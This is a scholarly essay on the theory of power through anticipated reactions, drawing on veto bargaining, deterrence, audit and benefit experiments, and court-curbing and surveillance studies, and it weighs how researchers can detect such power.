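The frequency of reversals thus depends more on B's uncertainty than on A's power. If B is fully informed, there are no reversals, however powerful A is. If A wants 3 and can overturn at a cost of 2, A may overturn every decision or none, depending on what B believes. But uncertainty alone is not enough to produce reversals. In the row where strict As make up half the total, B is about as unsure as it can be which kind it faces, and A still overturns nothing.

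These results support Friedrich's inference from a single reversal. When B chooses 8 and A overturns it, an observer can conclude that A has power and that B wanted more than 5. If B chose 5 on other occasions, it was probably making a concession. B would never choose a policy higher than its ideal, so its ideal must be at least 8. Each choice of 5 therefore gave up at least 3 points, provided that B wanted much the same thing on those occasions and A could react in the same way.

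### Presidents who veto and presidents who do not

Political scientists have developed models of this kind most fully for the American president's veto. The president is A, and Congress is B because it writes the bill first. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) builds on a model of take-it-or-leave-it offers by the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal. In the chapter *Models of Veto Bargaining*, Cameron calls the basic model's mechanism "the power of anticipated response". He then adds uncertainty, which makes Congress more cautious and shifts the balance somewhat towards the president, but also makes vetoes possible. The same shift occurs in the second table above, where B chooses 5 when half of all As are strict, and even an A that wants 6 benefits from B's caution.

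A veto differs from A's right to overturn in one important way. It brings back the existing policy, whatever that is, and does not install the president's ideal. Suppose the existing policy is 3 and A wants 6. Overturning would leave A 3 points from its ideal and cost it another 2, so it would rather accept 9, and B gets everything it wants. A president who dislikes the existing policy can therefore have a veto and get little from it. (In the American system Congress can also override a veto by two-thirds of both houses, which weakens the president further.)

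Cameron reports in a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, that presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of enactments between 1945 and 1992. The rate was as high as 20 per cent for very important enactments when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The low overall rate could mean that Congress usually knew what the president would accept, but it could equally mean that most bills were ones no president would have cared about. The higher rate is more informative because it shows that serious disagreements sometimes ended in a veto.

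The number of vetoes is a poor guide to a president's strength. In his first term, Grover Cleveland vetoed 304 bills, most of which would have given veterans' benefits to individuals who did not qualify for them. Gerald Ford relied heavily on the veto when he faced huge opposition majorities after Watergate and had few other means of governing. George W. Bush vetoed very little in his first years, partly, according to Cameron, because congressional Democrats were deferential after the attacks of September 2001.

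Cameron also describes vetoes that Congress wants. Before an election, the opposition may send the president a popular bill that he is sure to reject, so that voters will see how extreme he is. Cameron says scholars usually regard the family leave bill vetoed by George H. W. Bush as the classic example. In such a case, Congress has judged the president correctly, but voters are uncertain about his views. A reversal, which otherwise harms B, is the purpose of the bill.

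The veto also shows how hard it can be to observe the capacity counterfactual. As Cameron points out, every president has had the veto, so nobody can compare Congress's bills with those it would send to a president without it. A change of party in the White House comes closer to the preference counterfactual, since the new president wants different things. But the new president also proposes different legislation, so Cameron warns that attributing the whole change in Congress's bills to the veto would exaggerate its effect.

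Presidents sometimes leave a trace without vetoing anything, by threatening a veto. Cameron considers these threats frequent and remarkably effective when the opposition controls Congress. But Guenther and Kernell write in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* that past research suggested threats largely fail, partly because a president risks little by making one, so Congress learns little from it. If Cameron is right, much of the president's influence is less hidden than the model implies, and a researcher who read only the list of vetoes would miss public evidence of it.

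### The challengers who remain

The study of international crises has a similar problem. Here B is a state considering whether to challenge another state, A, which might resist. Researchers distinguish general deterrence, in which the expectation of resistance prevents any challenge, from immediate deterrence, in which a defender tries to stop a challenge that has already begun. Successful general deterrence works through anticipated reactions and produces no crisis to study.

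In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two pairs of researchers disagreed about how often immediate deterrence works. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined most of the same cases, accepted only 10 as genuine tests of deterrence, and found at most 2 successes. They excluded cases where they doubted that the challenger meant to attack or the defender meant to resist. It seems odd that deterrence should succeed less often when the threats are more serious.

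Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains this by asking which states get into a crisis. A challenger that expects little resistance may begin a crisis in the hope of an easy gain, and will back down if the defender unexpectedly stands firm. A challenger that expects strong resistance will begin one only if it cares a great deal about the issue, and it then learns little from the defender's threat because it already expected resistance. So threats tend to fail where they are most believable, even though making a threat more believable should improve its chances in any one crisis.

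The numerical model produces the first part of this argument if Bs differ in how much they care about policy. When 20 per cent of As are strict, the B described above gambles on 8, and so does a B that cares only a quarter as much about each point. When half of all As are strict, only a B that cares more than twice as much will gamble. The Bs that A overturns are then unusually determined ones. They are a poor guide to all the others, which looked at the same A and chose 5. (Fearon's crises have further steps, in which the defender threatens and the challenger decides whether to go on.)

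Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used force against Venezuela to collect debts, after its diplomats concluded that the United States was highly unlikely to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although he probably would not have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, and supported Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation convinced German leaders that Russia would fight, but they did not back down.

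German leaders thought British intervention less likely. Fearon notes that many historians believe an earlier and more forceful warning from Grey might have averted the war, because Germany had not already taken British resistance into account. Friedrich had traced Grey's silence to his fear of the Liberal public. If these historians are right, Grey's anticipation of the public's reaction contributed to the war by leaving Germany to misjudge how Britain would react.

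This evidence is suggestive but limited. Fearon chose the cases to illustrate his argument, and the estimate of Bethmann's expectations relies heavily on his assistant's record of one conversation. The low success rate that Lebow and Stein found fits the argument, but they attributed it to psychological biases that lead strongly motivated leaders to disregard threats. The general warning does not depend on which explanation is right. A collection of crises omits states that never began one because they expected to lose, just as a collection of reversals omits officials who foresaw and avoided them.

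### As expectations settle

If B faces the same A repeatedly, B can learn. B at first believes that A wants 6, so it chooses 8 and has to accept 3. From then on it chooses 5. The only reversal in the record is of the first decision, and an investigator who starts with the second will see none.

The sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986) developed a general theory of this process in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*. They argue that as A and B come to know what to expect of each other, power becomes more stable and less visible. They state Friedrich's rule as a law and add a "law of shared awareness". A has no need to make demands or threats if it knows that B already understands what A wants and will do. If A thinks B has misunderstood, it has to show its power openly. Their examples are the workplace, where superiors rarely threaten anyone over routine tasks, and the family, where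 parents use power openly because they doubt that young children know what to expect.

They also argue that power grows as it becomes less visible. If A never has to carry out a threat, it keeps the resources it would have used, and its reputation makes B comply more readily. In the numerical model, the first reversal reduces A's payoff by 2. A loses nothing after that, while B continues to concede.

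Samuel and Zelditch derived these conclusions from assumptions and did not test them. They admitted building the theory to account for their own intuitions about power, so its agreement with those intuitions is not evidence for it. The theory can still be tested, because it implies that reversals should be most common when A or B is new, or when something has unsettled what they expect of each other.

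Research on the veto suggests that this is too simple. Cameron describes Nolan McCarty's argument that a new president has a special reason to veto bills, because a reputation for being hard to please will win concessions later. Congress foresees this and avoids provoking him early in his term. McCarty found support for such a "honeymoon" in the timing of vetoes. A new A may therefore overturn very little, for the same reason that B chose 5 when it could not tell which kind of A it faced.

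B can also learn without being reversed itself. Samuel and Zelditch point out that people form expectations from what others tell them, from experience with similar people, and from tradition. A newly appointed minister may know what Parliament will tolerate because his predecessor told him, and the predecessor may have learned it the same way. The reversal that first made the department cautious may have happened before anyone now working there arrived. An observer who follows Friedrich's rule and looks for that reversal in the recent record will not find it, and so will have no grounds for inferring an influence that still operates.

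## When anticipation counts as A's power

An investigator who knew exactly why B chose 5 might still wonder whether the choice showed that A had power. B may have chosen 5 because B feared A, was mistaken about A, or was impressed by A's judgement.

The first condition for calling the result A's power is that B's choice depends on how B expects A to react. If B would have chosen 5 whatever it expected from A, the expectation does not explain the choice. The second is that B's expectation depends on what A actually wants or can do, and not, for example, on a rumour unrelated to A. The third is that the result differs from what B would otherwise have done. The basic model meets all three conditions, because B knows that A wants 3 and can overturn B's choice, and B would otherwise have chosen 9. Harder cases show which conditions are necessary and whether together they are sufficient.

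### The chameleon and the satellite

Because Dahl had to rank senators by their votes, a senator who was good at guessing results could rank highest. Suppose one senator always guesses correctly and votes with the majority. Every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails, so he ranks above a senator who changes colleagues' minds but sometimes loses. Dahl called the guesser a chameleon and thought common sense would reverse the ranking, because the chameleon has no power over the Senate, which has power over him.

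A satellite is a chameleon who follows a single colleague. Dahl imagined that Senator Hoey always followed Senator George, whom nearly every seasoned observer considered the most powerful senator on foreign and tax policy. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anyone. Both men did rank in the top group in both areas, although Dahl had no evidence that Hoey was a satellite.

Dahl proposed treating such votes as doing nothing and estimating a senator's influence only from the bills the senator had worked for or against. This solves the problem in principle, but it requires the records that Dahl had been unable to find.

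Votes can't show who follows whom, because Hoey agrees with George exactly as often as George agrees with Hoey. Their beliefs could, because Hoey's vote depends on what he thinks George will do, while George's vote doesn't depend on what he thinks about Hoey.

The chameleon is a less certain case than Dahl suggested. He predicts how the majority will vote, not how it will react to him. Friedrich's rule applies only if he fears or hopes for something from the others, for example if he expects party leaders to punish anyone who votes against them. But perhaps he predicts the vote only because he enjoys being on the winning side, and nobody would mind if he voted the other way. Dahl did not say why the chameleon wants to vote with the majority, and the votes would look the same in either case.

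### Getting what one wants without trying

A may also get its way because other people happen to want the same thing. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck. In his definitions, quoted in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

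In the model, A is lucky in this sense if it wants 9, as B does. A then has no influence on the decision, though it would have had some if it had wanted 3. Comparing the result with what B would otherwise have done therefore tests A's influence over only one decision, and A can have no influence there but still be able to influence other decisions. *Essays in Power, Freedom, and Success* draws a related distinction, defining power as the ability to force an outcome and success as getting what one wants.

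The words "without trying" are misleading when A and B disagree. In the basic model, A does nothing and policy is 5 instead of 9. Suppose A is satisfied with any policy from 1 to 5. It is certain to get one without trying, and trying would not make that more certain. By Barry's definitions A is then perfectly lucky and not at all decisive, even though it gets this result because B knows that A would overturn anything higher. A still has power by Barry's definition, because it could defeat a B that ignored it. But an investigator who treated everything A got without trying as mere luck would miss every successful case of anticipated reactions.

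The political theorist Keith Dowding took the idea further, arguing that some groups are "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are his main example. Elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to socialism, so capitalists don't need to intervene. He warned against assuming that if one group is powerless, another must be stopping it. He also said that politicians may avoid offending businessmen for fear that the businessmen will intervene, which is Friedrich's rule. Dowding mentioned this separately from luck, but it also gives businessmen what they want without their having to act.

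Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on business, since a government's prospects at the next election depend on how capitalists behave. They also object that luck poorly explains an advantage that persists for generations. They argue that the power of capitalists differs between countries because people made different political choices, and cite the distribution of income and welfare in Scandinavia as evidence.

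This reply works better against the word "luck" than against Dowding's distinction. People can benefit from a policy they had no part in bringing about, and Lukes and Haglund agree that one has to show that power is present. Dowding also suggests a test, since a merely lucky group cannot respond when someone challenges its interests. In the model, if A wants 9 and B changes its mind and wants 3, an A with the right to overturn will get 7, the lowest policy it would tolerate, while an A without that right will have to accept 3. But the test requires somebody to change sides or issue a challenge, and people may not dare to challenge a group they fear enough.

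### Imagined power

Suppose A lost its right to overturn B's choice last week, and B has not heard. B still chooses 5. Removing A would change nothing if B did not find out, but if B learned that A had lost the right, B would move policy to 9.

The belief counterfactual, which changes what B believes about A but leaves A unchanged, isolates this mistake. The capacity counterfactual both takes away A's means and informs B. Here A has no means to take away, so the whole difference of 4 points comes from informing B. The table shows the two changes separately.

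| | B believes A can overturn | B believes A cannot overturn |
|---|---|---|
| A can overturn | B chooses 5, and policy is 5 | B chooses 9, and policy is 3 |
| A cannot overturn | B chooses 5, and policy is 5 | B chooses 9, and policy is 9 |

B's choice depends only on what B believes. Whether A actually has the right affects the result only if B thinks A doesn't have it and A then has to use it.

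There is a good case for calling the imagined version power. B makes the same concession as it would to an A that could really overturn its choice, and has the same reason to resent it. A could also exploit the mistake. If A let B know that it now wanted 2, B would give up another point and choose 4. Samuel and Zelditch criticise some earlier theories for leaving out reputation, which can make A seem more powerful than its resources justify. Lukes and Haglund point out that people usually acquire such reputations through what they do, so A may have caused B's fear. The philosopher Rainer Forst goes further and calls power "noumenal", meaning that it works through the reasons people act on, and a mistaken reason can move B as effectively as a sound one.

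But even if power requires B to have a reason, that reason may not be enough to make the power A's. Besch argues in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* that Forst's claim is either trivial or true only of some forms of power. According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. If A cannot exploit B's mistake, A has no such control.

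Imagined power is also fragile, because it ends when B learns the truth. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge argues that a general theory of power would have to identify a causal capacity that is stable across a wide range of circumstances. Imagined power hardly meets this requirement. However, Menge concludes that theories based on force, resources or collective acceptance don't meet it either, so the requirement may exclude much of what people ordinarily call power.

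The sociologist George Homans left the same question open in his definition of power, which compares what A and B gain from dealing with each other, "at least as perceived by B". In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin asks why the definition mentions the real situation at all if B's perceptions are what matter.

When B is mistaken about A, whether A has power can depend on what the mistake is. Suppose B is wrong about A's means but follows A's wishes closely, so that B would choose 8 instead of 5 if A wanted 6 instead of 3. A's wishes then affect policy, and A could change policy on purpose if it noticed this, so it is reasonable to say that A has power until B discovers the mistake. But if B's idea of what A wants comes from a rumour that A did not start and cannot change, B will choose 5 whatever A wants. B's belief still holds it back, but A has no power over the result. Similarly, if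 a minister drops a plan for fear of a committee that Parliament has abolished, the committee has no power over the minister because it no longer exists.

A belief can also be correct without depending on A's present wishes. Suppose officials learned from their predecessors that Parliament wants 3, which it still does, and they choose 5. If Parliament came to want 6, they would still choose 5. Parliament would tolerate that too, so the officials would not learn from a reversal that their information was out of date. They defer because today's Parliament can overturn their decisions, but how much they concede depends on what an earlier Parliament wanted.

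### An A that does not know

In the numerical model, A can be like the unchallenged group in *Two Faces of Power*, which dominates others without being aware of it. A needs to know only what B chose and whether it is worth overturning. A need not know that B wanted 9, and after seeing B choose 5 a hundred times, it may conclude that B is a moderate. B's choice still depends on its belief about A, that belief is correct because of what A wants and can do, and policy is 4 points lower as a result. To deny that A has power, one would have to add a condition about A's state of mind.

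Requiring that A intend the result seems too strict. Lukes and Haglund argue that investors exercise power when their decisions put people they don't know out of work, even if the investors never think about those people. White (1971) considers a weaker condition, that A should normally have a favourable attitude to the effects. White chose the word "favourable" because it is so general, and concluded that this generality makes a precise analysis of power impossible. An A that is unaware of its influence can easily meet White's condition, since it may still be pleased that policy is 5.

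The condition matters in cases where A's influence is unwelcome to A. Dahl's measure of power ignores what A intends. In his hypothetical example, whenever he asks his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, although he would otherwise have stayed home. Dahl called this "negative power" and noted that people often said Stalin had it over the American Congress, which voted on foreign aid with him in mind. Friedrich's Liberal voters are similar, since their influence on Grey may have helped bring about a war they did not want. It would be odd to say that they had power over whether Britain went to war.

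Sometimes it is hard to say who A is. Lukes and Haglund discuss Václav Havel's story of a Czech greengrocer who displays a sign saying "Workers of the World, Unite!" in his shop. Nobody reads it. He puts it up because everyone else does, and because he might lose his peace and security if he didn't. His sign helps show the next shopkeeper what is expected. The regime is the obvious A, but the greengrocer also fears isolation from people who may be complying for the same reason. Each adds a little to the pressure on the others, probably without meaning to.

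### Deferring to someone who knows better

Suppose A has no right to overturn B's choice, but B thinks A understands the problem better. B would have chosen 9 on its own. It expects A to recommend 3, takes that as evidence for a lower number, and settles on 5. If it had expected A to recommend 6, it would have chosen a number higher than 5. B's choice varies with A's actual opinion and differs from what B would have chosen without it.

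Many writers would not call this power. *Power, Soft or Deep?* treats rational persuasion as separate from "power-over", which includes force and threats. Bachrach and Baratz would also exclude it, because they required that B fear a serious loss. Samuel and Zelditch point out that Dahl and the sociologist Max Weber used the word much more broadly, to cover persuasion and authority as well as coercion. Samuel and Zelditch prefer the economist John Harsanyi's narrower use, in which B complies to gain a reward or avoid a penalty.

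Either usage is defensible, but an investigator still needs to know whether B is acting from fear or trust, because different changes would alter B's behavior in each case. If B is afraid of A, it will behave differently when A cannot find out what it did. If B trusts A's judgment, it will behave the same way in secret, but will change its mind if it learns that A is often wrong. Strictly speaking, a trusting B is forecasting A's opinion and using it as information, not anticipating a reaction.

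Trust in A's judgment and fear of A's reaction often occur together. A junior doctor who orders the test she expects the consultant to want may both respect his knowledge and dread being questioned about her choice. People who write what they expect an AI system to approve may have similarly mixed motives. Trust can also be a result of power. If A controls what B reads, B may think A knows better because A has kept contrary evidence from B.

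### Nagel's proposal

Jack Nagel tried to define power in a way that would include anticipated reactions. In *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968), he argued that two of Dahl's conditions, a positive action by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B, wrongly exclude them. He thought these conditions also excluded influence through manipulating information. In a 1975 book he proposed that A has power over an outcome if A's preferences about that outcome cause it. Samuel and Zelditch write that Nagel wanted to explain Friedrich's law, so he based his theory on expected utility, in which B weighs each possible consequence by how likely B thinks it is.

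The proposal gives sensible answers in several difficult cases. In the basic model, the preference counterfactual shows that policy is 5 because A wants 3. It does not matter that A does nothing or does not know that B is conceding anything. The proposal also correctly ranks George above Hoey in the satellite case, because George's preferences affect Hoey's vote but Hoey's preferences do not affect George's vote.

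Nagel's definition also excludes effects that A causes without wanting anything from B. Baldwin discusses a slow driver with a queue of cars behind him, an example that the political scientist Harry Eckstein had used to illustrate power. By Nagel's definition, the driver has power over the people behind him if they are late because he wants to delay them, but not if he merely drives slowly.

Baldwin finds Nagel's approach useful for commerce too. When a shop displays a price, buyer and seller can each predict what the other will accept, and an observer sees little sign that either influences the other. Nagel advised against looking for an exact sequence of action and response in such cases. This is good advice, but an investigator who follows it needs other evidence that A's preferences affected the outcome.

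Other cases are harder for the proposal to handle. If B cooks A's favourite dinner out of affection, A's preference causes the dinner, yet few people would say that A has power over B. The same problem arises if B trusts A and A's preference simply expresses A's judgement about the best policy. These cases can count as power in a broad sense, but the proposal then needs a further condition, such as B's fear of a penalty, to separate them from domination. In Dahl's example of the father and son, the father's wish to have the lawn mown causes the boy to go swimming, which shows that it also matters how a preference causes an outcome.

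When A and B both want 9, whether A's preference caused B to choose 9 depends on what that preference is compared with. If A had wanted 3, B would have chosen 5, which suggests that A's preference mattered. If A had not cared about policy, B would still have chosen 9, which suggests that it did not. An investigator has to state which comparison they are using, because the word "cause" does not settle it.

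Lukes and Haglund describe a kind of power that is even harder for Nagel to accommodate. A judge who sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt is supposed to disregard his own wishes. A company that settles a lawsuit because it expects to lose has anticipated the judge's reaction, but a conscientious judge would rule against the company even if he privately hoped it would win. A defender of Nagel could count the judge's commitment to the law as the relevant preference. That seems acceptable, but "preference" then covers anything that disposes A to react in a certain way, including a duty A would rather not have.

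Some voting theorists object to using preferences to measure power. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler hold that power is an ability, like the solubility of salt, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what one person can bring about depends on how others respond, which depends partly on what they think that person wants. They cite David Hume, who did not consider himself in the power of an armed enemy who walked past him. Hume wrote that the enemy's fear of the magistrate was as strong a restraint as iron, and in this example the magistrate is A, even though he does nothing.

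The dispute makes a practical difference when A has the right to overturn B's choice but would find it very costly. When overturning costs A 6, B ignores A and chooses 9. On Braham and Holler's view, A's legal right gives it the same ability it would have if overturning cost nothing. Napel and Widgrén would give little or no weight to an action A would never choose. They are surely right if the aim is to explain what B does, because B responds only to reactions it thinks A might carry out. The unused right still matters, since A could begin to influence B if the cost fell or if A came to care more about policy.

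### How a reaction that never happens can matter

A more basic objection is that A's reaction cannot cause B's choice. A would react only after B had chosen, and a cause has to come before its effect. In the successful cases A never reacts, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything. Dahl illustrated his condition about the order of events with an imaginary company whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from his top officials. Investigation shows that the head of the sales department had first proposed every policy to him, so the president leads less than he appears to.

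A's present disposition and B's belief about it cause B's choice, not A's reaction. Before B chooses, A already wants 3 and has the right to overturn. B has learned this and believes that A would overturn a choice of 9, so it chooses 5. In the same way, people keep a vase away from the edge of a shelf because it is brittle now, even if it never breaks.

Dahl's condition about time can therefore be kept if it applies to A's preferences and means instead of A's acts. His requirement of a connection between A and B can also be kept. He left the connection undefined, but here it is the information about A that reaches B, perhaps through a speech, a newspaper or a colleague's warning.

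Sometimes B anticipates the reaction of an A that is not yet able to react. Suppose a minister gives up a long contract because she expects the opposition to win next year's election and cancel it. The opposition already dislikes the contract, and many voters have already decided how to vote. These present facts explain her decision, so the opposition has some power over it before taking office, although it shares that power with the voters. Now suppose she gives up the contract because of what she expects parliament to want in fifty years. Most members of that future parliament have no views about the contract yet, and many have not been born. They have no disposition that could affect her, so they have no power over her decision, however accurately she predicts what they will want.

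## How researchers have detected it

B's choice depends on what A wants, what A can do, and what B believes about both. To detect an anticipated reaction, a researcher can look for people for whom one of these changed before A reacted to anything they did, and compare them with similar people for whom it did not change. Crenson had no such change to study in Gary, where U.S. Steel was dominant throughout. Other researchers have found or created such changes.

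### Audits announced before the work began

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national development programme, typically about $8,800, which was more than its usual annual budget. Local officials bought the materials and hired the workers, so they could bill the project for more rock or labour than they used and keep the difference.

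The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of these projects. After the programme awarded the money but before building began, Olken's staff told 283 randomly selected villages that the agency would definitely audit them. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit. In the terms used here, the agency is A and the officials are B.

Officials do not record what they steal, so Olken had to estimate it himself. When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because builders always lose some material, he had four short test roads built from known quantities to measure the loss.

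In the villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the villages that expected an audit. The difference is 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third of the missing share in the villages with the usual chance.

Most of this change cannot have come from the auditors' corrections. They visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, and returned to audit all 283 only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference in effect between villages that had an early visit and villages that did not, and concluded that the threat of an audit had reduced the theft. The early visits served to show everyone in the subdistrict that the threat was real. This is close to the situation Friedrich described, in which people have seen A act once and are careful from then on.

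It is less clear whose reaction the officials feared. The auditors reported some fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but most faults concerned paperwork, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. But the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting, and the threat of an audit had its largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. This suggests that some officials were worried about the voters.

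Olken also tried involving villagers without using auditors. In some villages, his staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Missing wages did fall substantially, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to check them. Officials may have little to fear from villagers who come to a meeting without evidence.

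The main result is somewhat fragile statistically. For spending on the roads alone, one of Olken's three estimation methods gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which is not significant. He explains that this method in effect discards groups of subdistricts where every usable village was in the same condition. When he also includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, all three methods give a reduction of about 9 points.

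The officials may also have found other ways to profit. Expecting an audit made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. The auditors did not check who was related to whom. Olken thinks nepotism may have replaced some of the theft, although an official who wanted a better road might also have hired relatives because he trusted them. If Olken is right about nepotism, these officials resemble Grey, who responded to Parliament partly by acting where it could not see him.

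### A letter about compulsory services

Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, studied people who claimed unemployment benefits in Kentucky between October 1994 and June 1996. The state scored each claimant from 1 to 20 based on how long it predicted they would stay on benefits, and required those with the highest scores to attend services such as job-search workshops. When a local office had places for only some of the claimants with the same score, the places were assigned at random. This produced a group of 1,236 people who had to attend and a comparison group of 745 who did not have to.

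Those who had to attend learned of it from a letter, which usually arrived in the third or fourth week of a claim. It warned that they could lose their benefits if they failed to take part. About 13 per cent of this group stopped claiming after the first two weeks, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. The 13 per cent left at about the time the letter came, before they had received any services.

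On average, the people who had to attend earned $1,054 more over the following year. Nearly all of the gain came in the first six months, which suggests that they went back to work sooner rather than found better-paid jobs. Black and colleagues infer that many of those who left were ready to work and preferred working to attending. They also cite experiments in Britain and Washington State in which people left benefits at a higher rate when they received notice of an interview.

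The services were not very demanding. Staff referred about three-quarters of those who attended the first session to activities that typically took four to six hours. Black and colleagues wondered whether the effect would shrink as later claimants learned this, but found no systematic pattern over time. This may be because people who leave to avoid the services never find out how undemanding they are. Bachrach and Baratz's misanticipated reactions can last for the same reason.

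The size of the effect is uncertain. By one measure, people who had to attend received benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks. At the average payment of $168 a week, this should have saved about $370 per person, but the measured saving was only $143, less than one week's benefits. Black and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to records of people who claimed a second time, and concluded that 2.2 weeks may be somewhat too high. The random comparison also covers only 1,981 of the 57,779 claimants in the period, although these claimants looked much like the rest.

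The Kentucky agency sent a letter with an explicit warning, so it was not a silent A, and it met Bachrach and Baratz's requirement that A communicate what it expects. But the agency asked people to attend, and some left instead. A list of people who received the services would not show that the services had affected those who left.

### When a study starts too late

In Java and Kentucky, B reacted to news of a measure before the measure began. This is a problem for the many studies that compare conduct before and after a law or programme takes effect, because they usually assume that people do not change their conduct until the measure begins (the "no anticipation" assumption). If people change it when they hear the news, the "before" period already contains part of the effect.

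Suppose many ministers each face the decision in the numerical model. At first, Parliament cannot overturn their choices, and they all choose 9. The government then announces that Parliament will be able to overturn them from year 3. Half of the ministers adjust in year 2 because their programmes will still be running in year 3, while the rest wait.

| Year | Parliament's right to overturn | Ministers who choose 5 | Average policy |
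|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet announced | 0% | 9 |
| 2 | Announced | 50% | 7 |
| 3 | In force | 100% | 5 |

A researcher who compares year 3 with year 2 will conclude that Parliament's new right moved policy by 2 points. The true effect is 4 points, which appears only in a comparison with year 1. If all the ministers had adjusted in year 2, the researcher would find no effect and might conclude that the right was useless.

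The Kentucky figures show how large this error can be. After two weeks, the share of people still on benefits was already 8.3 points lower in the group that had to attend. The gap peaked at 11 points in week 12. A researcher who used the two-week gap as a baseline would credit the programme with less than 3 points. Black and colleagues avoided this error by counting from the start of each claim and using a comparison group that received no letter.

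Starting the comparison before the announcement may not fully solve the problem, because officials may hear rumours of a measure earlier still, and the best-connected will probably hear first. The comparison can also exaggerate the effect instead of understating it. If ministers rush through their most ambitious programmes before Parliament gains its right, year 2's programmes will be unusually bold, and the drop in year 3 will look larger than the effect really is.

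### Bills that hardly ever pass

The researchers in Java and Kentucky studied changes in what A was likely to do to B. Researchers can also hold A's formal powers fixed and look for changes in what A seems to want. Clark did this for the United States Supreme Court, which can strike down laws passed by Congress, in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009). Members of Congress who are angry with the Court sometimes introduce bills to limit its power. Many never even get a committee hearing.

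Clark collected every such bill from 1877 to 2006 and compared the number introduced in one year with the number of federal laws the Court struck down in the next. The Court struck down fewer laws after years with many bills. It struck down 284 laws over the whole period, and Clark's statistical model predicts that it would have struck down another 143 if there had been no such bills.

Clark interviewed three justices and ten former law clerks to find out why the justices would care about bills that have little chance of passing. One justice told him that Congress, and especially the House, understood the public's mood better than the Court did. Clark concluded that the justices take the bills as a sign that the Court is losing public support, which it needs because it cannot enforce its own decisions. On this account, A is mainly the public, and the justices learn what A wants from Congress.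 The alternative explanation is that the justices fear Congress itself and think it might eventually pass one of the bills.

Clark tried to separate these explanations by asking whose bills had more effect. If the justices feared that a bill would pass, they should be most cautious when the opposing party controlled Congress. But if they used the bills as information about the public, they should give less weight to bills from their opponents, who have a motive to exaggerate the public's anger. Clark reported a clear effect only when the Court and Congress were aligned, as the second explanation predicts.

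This test is weaker than it looks. Clark's figure for an opposed Congress includes the Court's estimated tendency to strike down more laws under such a Congress, whether or not there are any bills. That tendency is not an effect of the bills. If it is left out, his published coefficients imply that 25 bills, compared with none, reduce the number of laws struck down by about 54 per cent when the two are aligned and about 67 per cent when they are opposed. The difference between these percentages is well within the margin of error, so the test does not favour either explanation. (Clark later issued a one-page correction to the article, *The Separation of Powers, Court‐Curbing and Judicial Legitimacy Erratum* (2016).)

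The justices would be anticipating a reaction under either explanation, so the broader finding doesn't depend on this test, but it does require that the bills caused the restraint. Members of Congress don't introduce such bills at random, and whatever prompts them to do so may also affect the Court directly. Clark allowed for changes in the Court's membership, but his direct measure of public confidence in the Court covers only 32 years.

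Clark's counts also have problems. Catalano (2025) points out that nearly all studies of this subject, including Clark's, treat every proposal to curb a court as equally meaningful, so a bill that would remove the Court's jurisdiction over a whole class of cases counts the same as a minor one. The number of laws struck down is also ambiguous, since it may fall because the Court upholds more laws or because it avoids constitutional questions altogether. Clark recognised this and preferred the simple count partly for that reason. A justice who avoids a question for fear of the public has also anticipated a reaction, but a researcher who looked only at the share of challenged laws struck down could miss it.

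### Readers who learn that they are watched

In June 2013, newspapers revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The monitoring had been going on for years, but public knowledge of it increased suddenly, so the disclosures came close to producing the belief counterfactual.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney used the disclosures to study Wikipedia readers. He chose 48 articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. To check that people considered these subjects sensitive, he asked 415 internet users questions such as whether they would delete their browsing history after reading about them. He then examined monthly visits to the articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all.

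Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at that point. Simply comparing the averages for the two periods could have made a long decline look like an effect of the disclosures. Visits fell immediately by about 30 per cent. According to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, they fell more for the subjects that people had rated most sensitive. Penney ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check whether the drop reflected a general fall in traffic.

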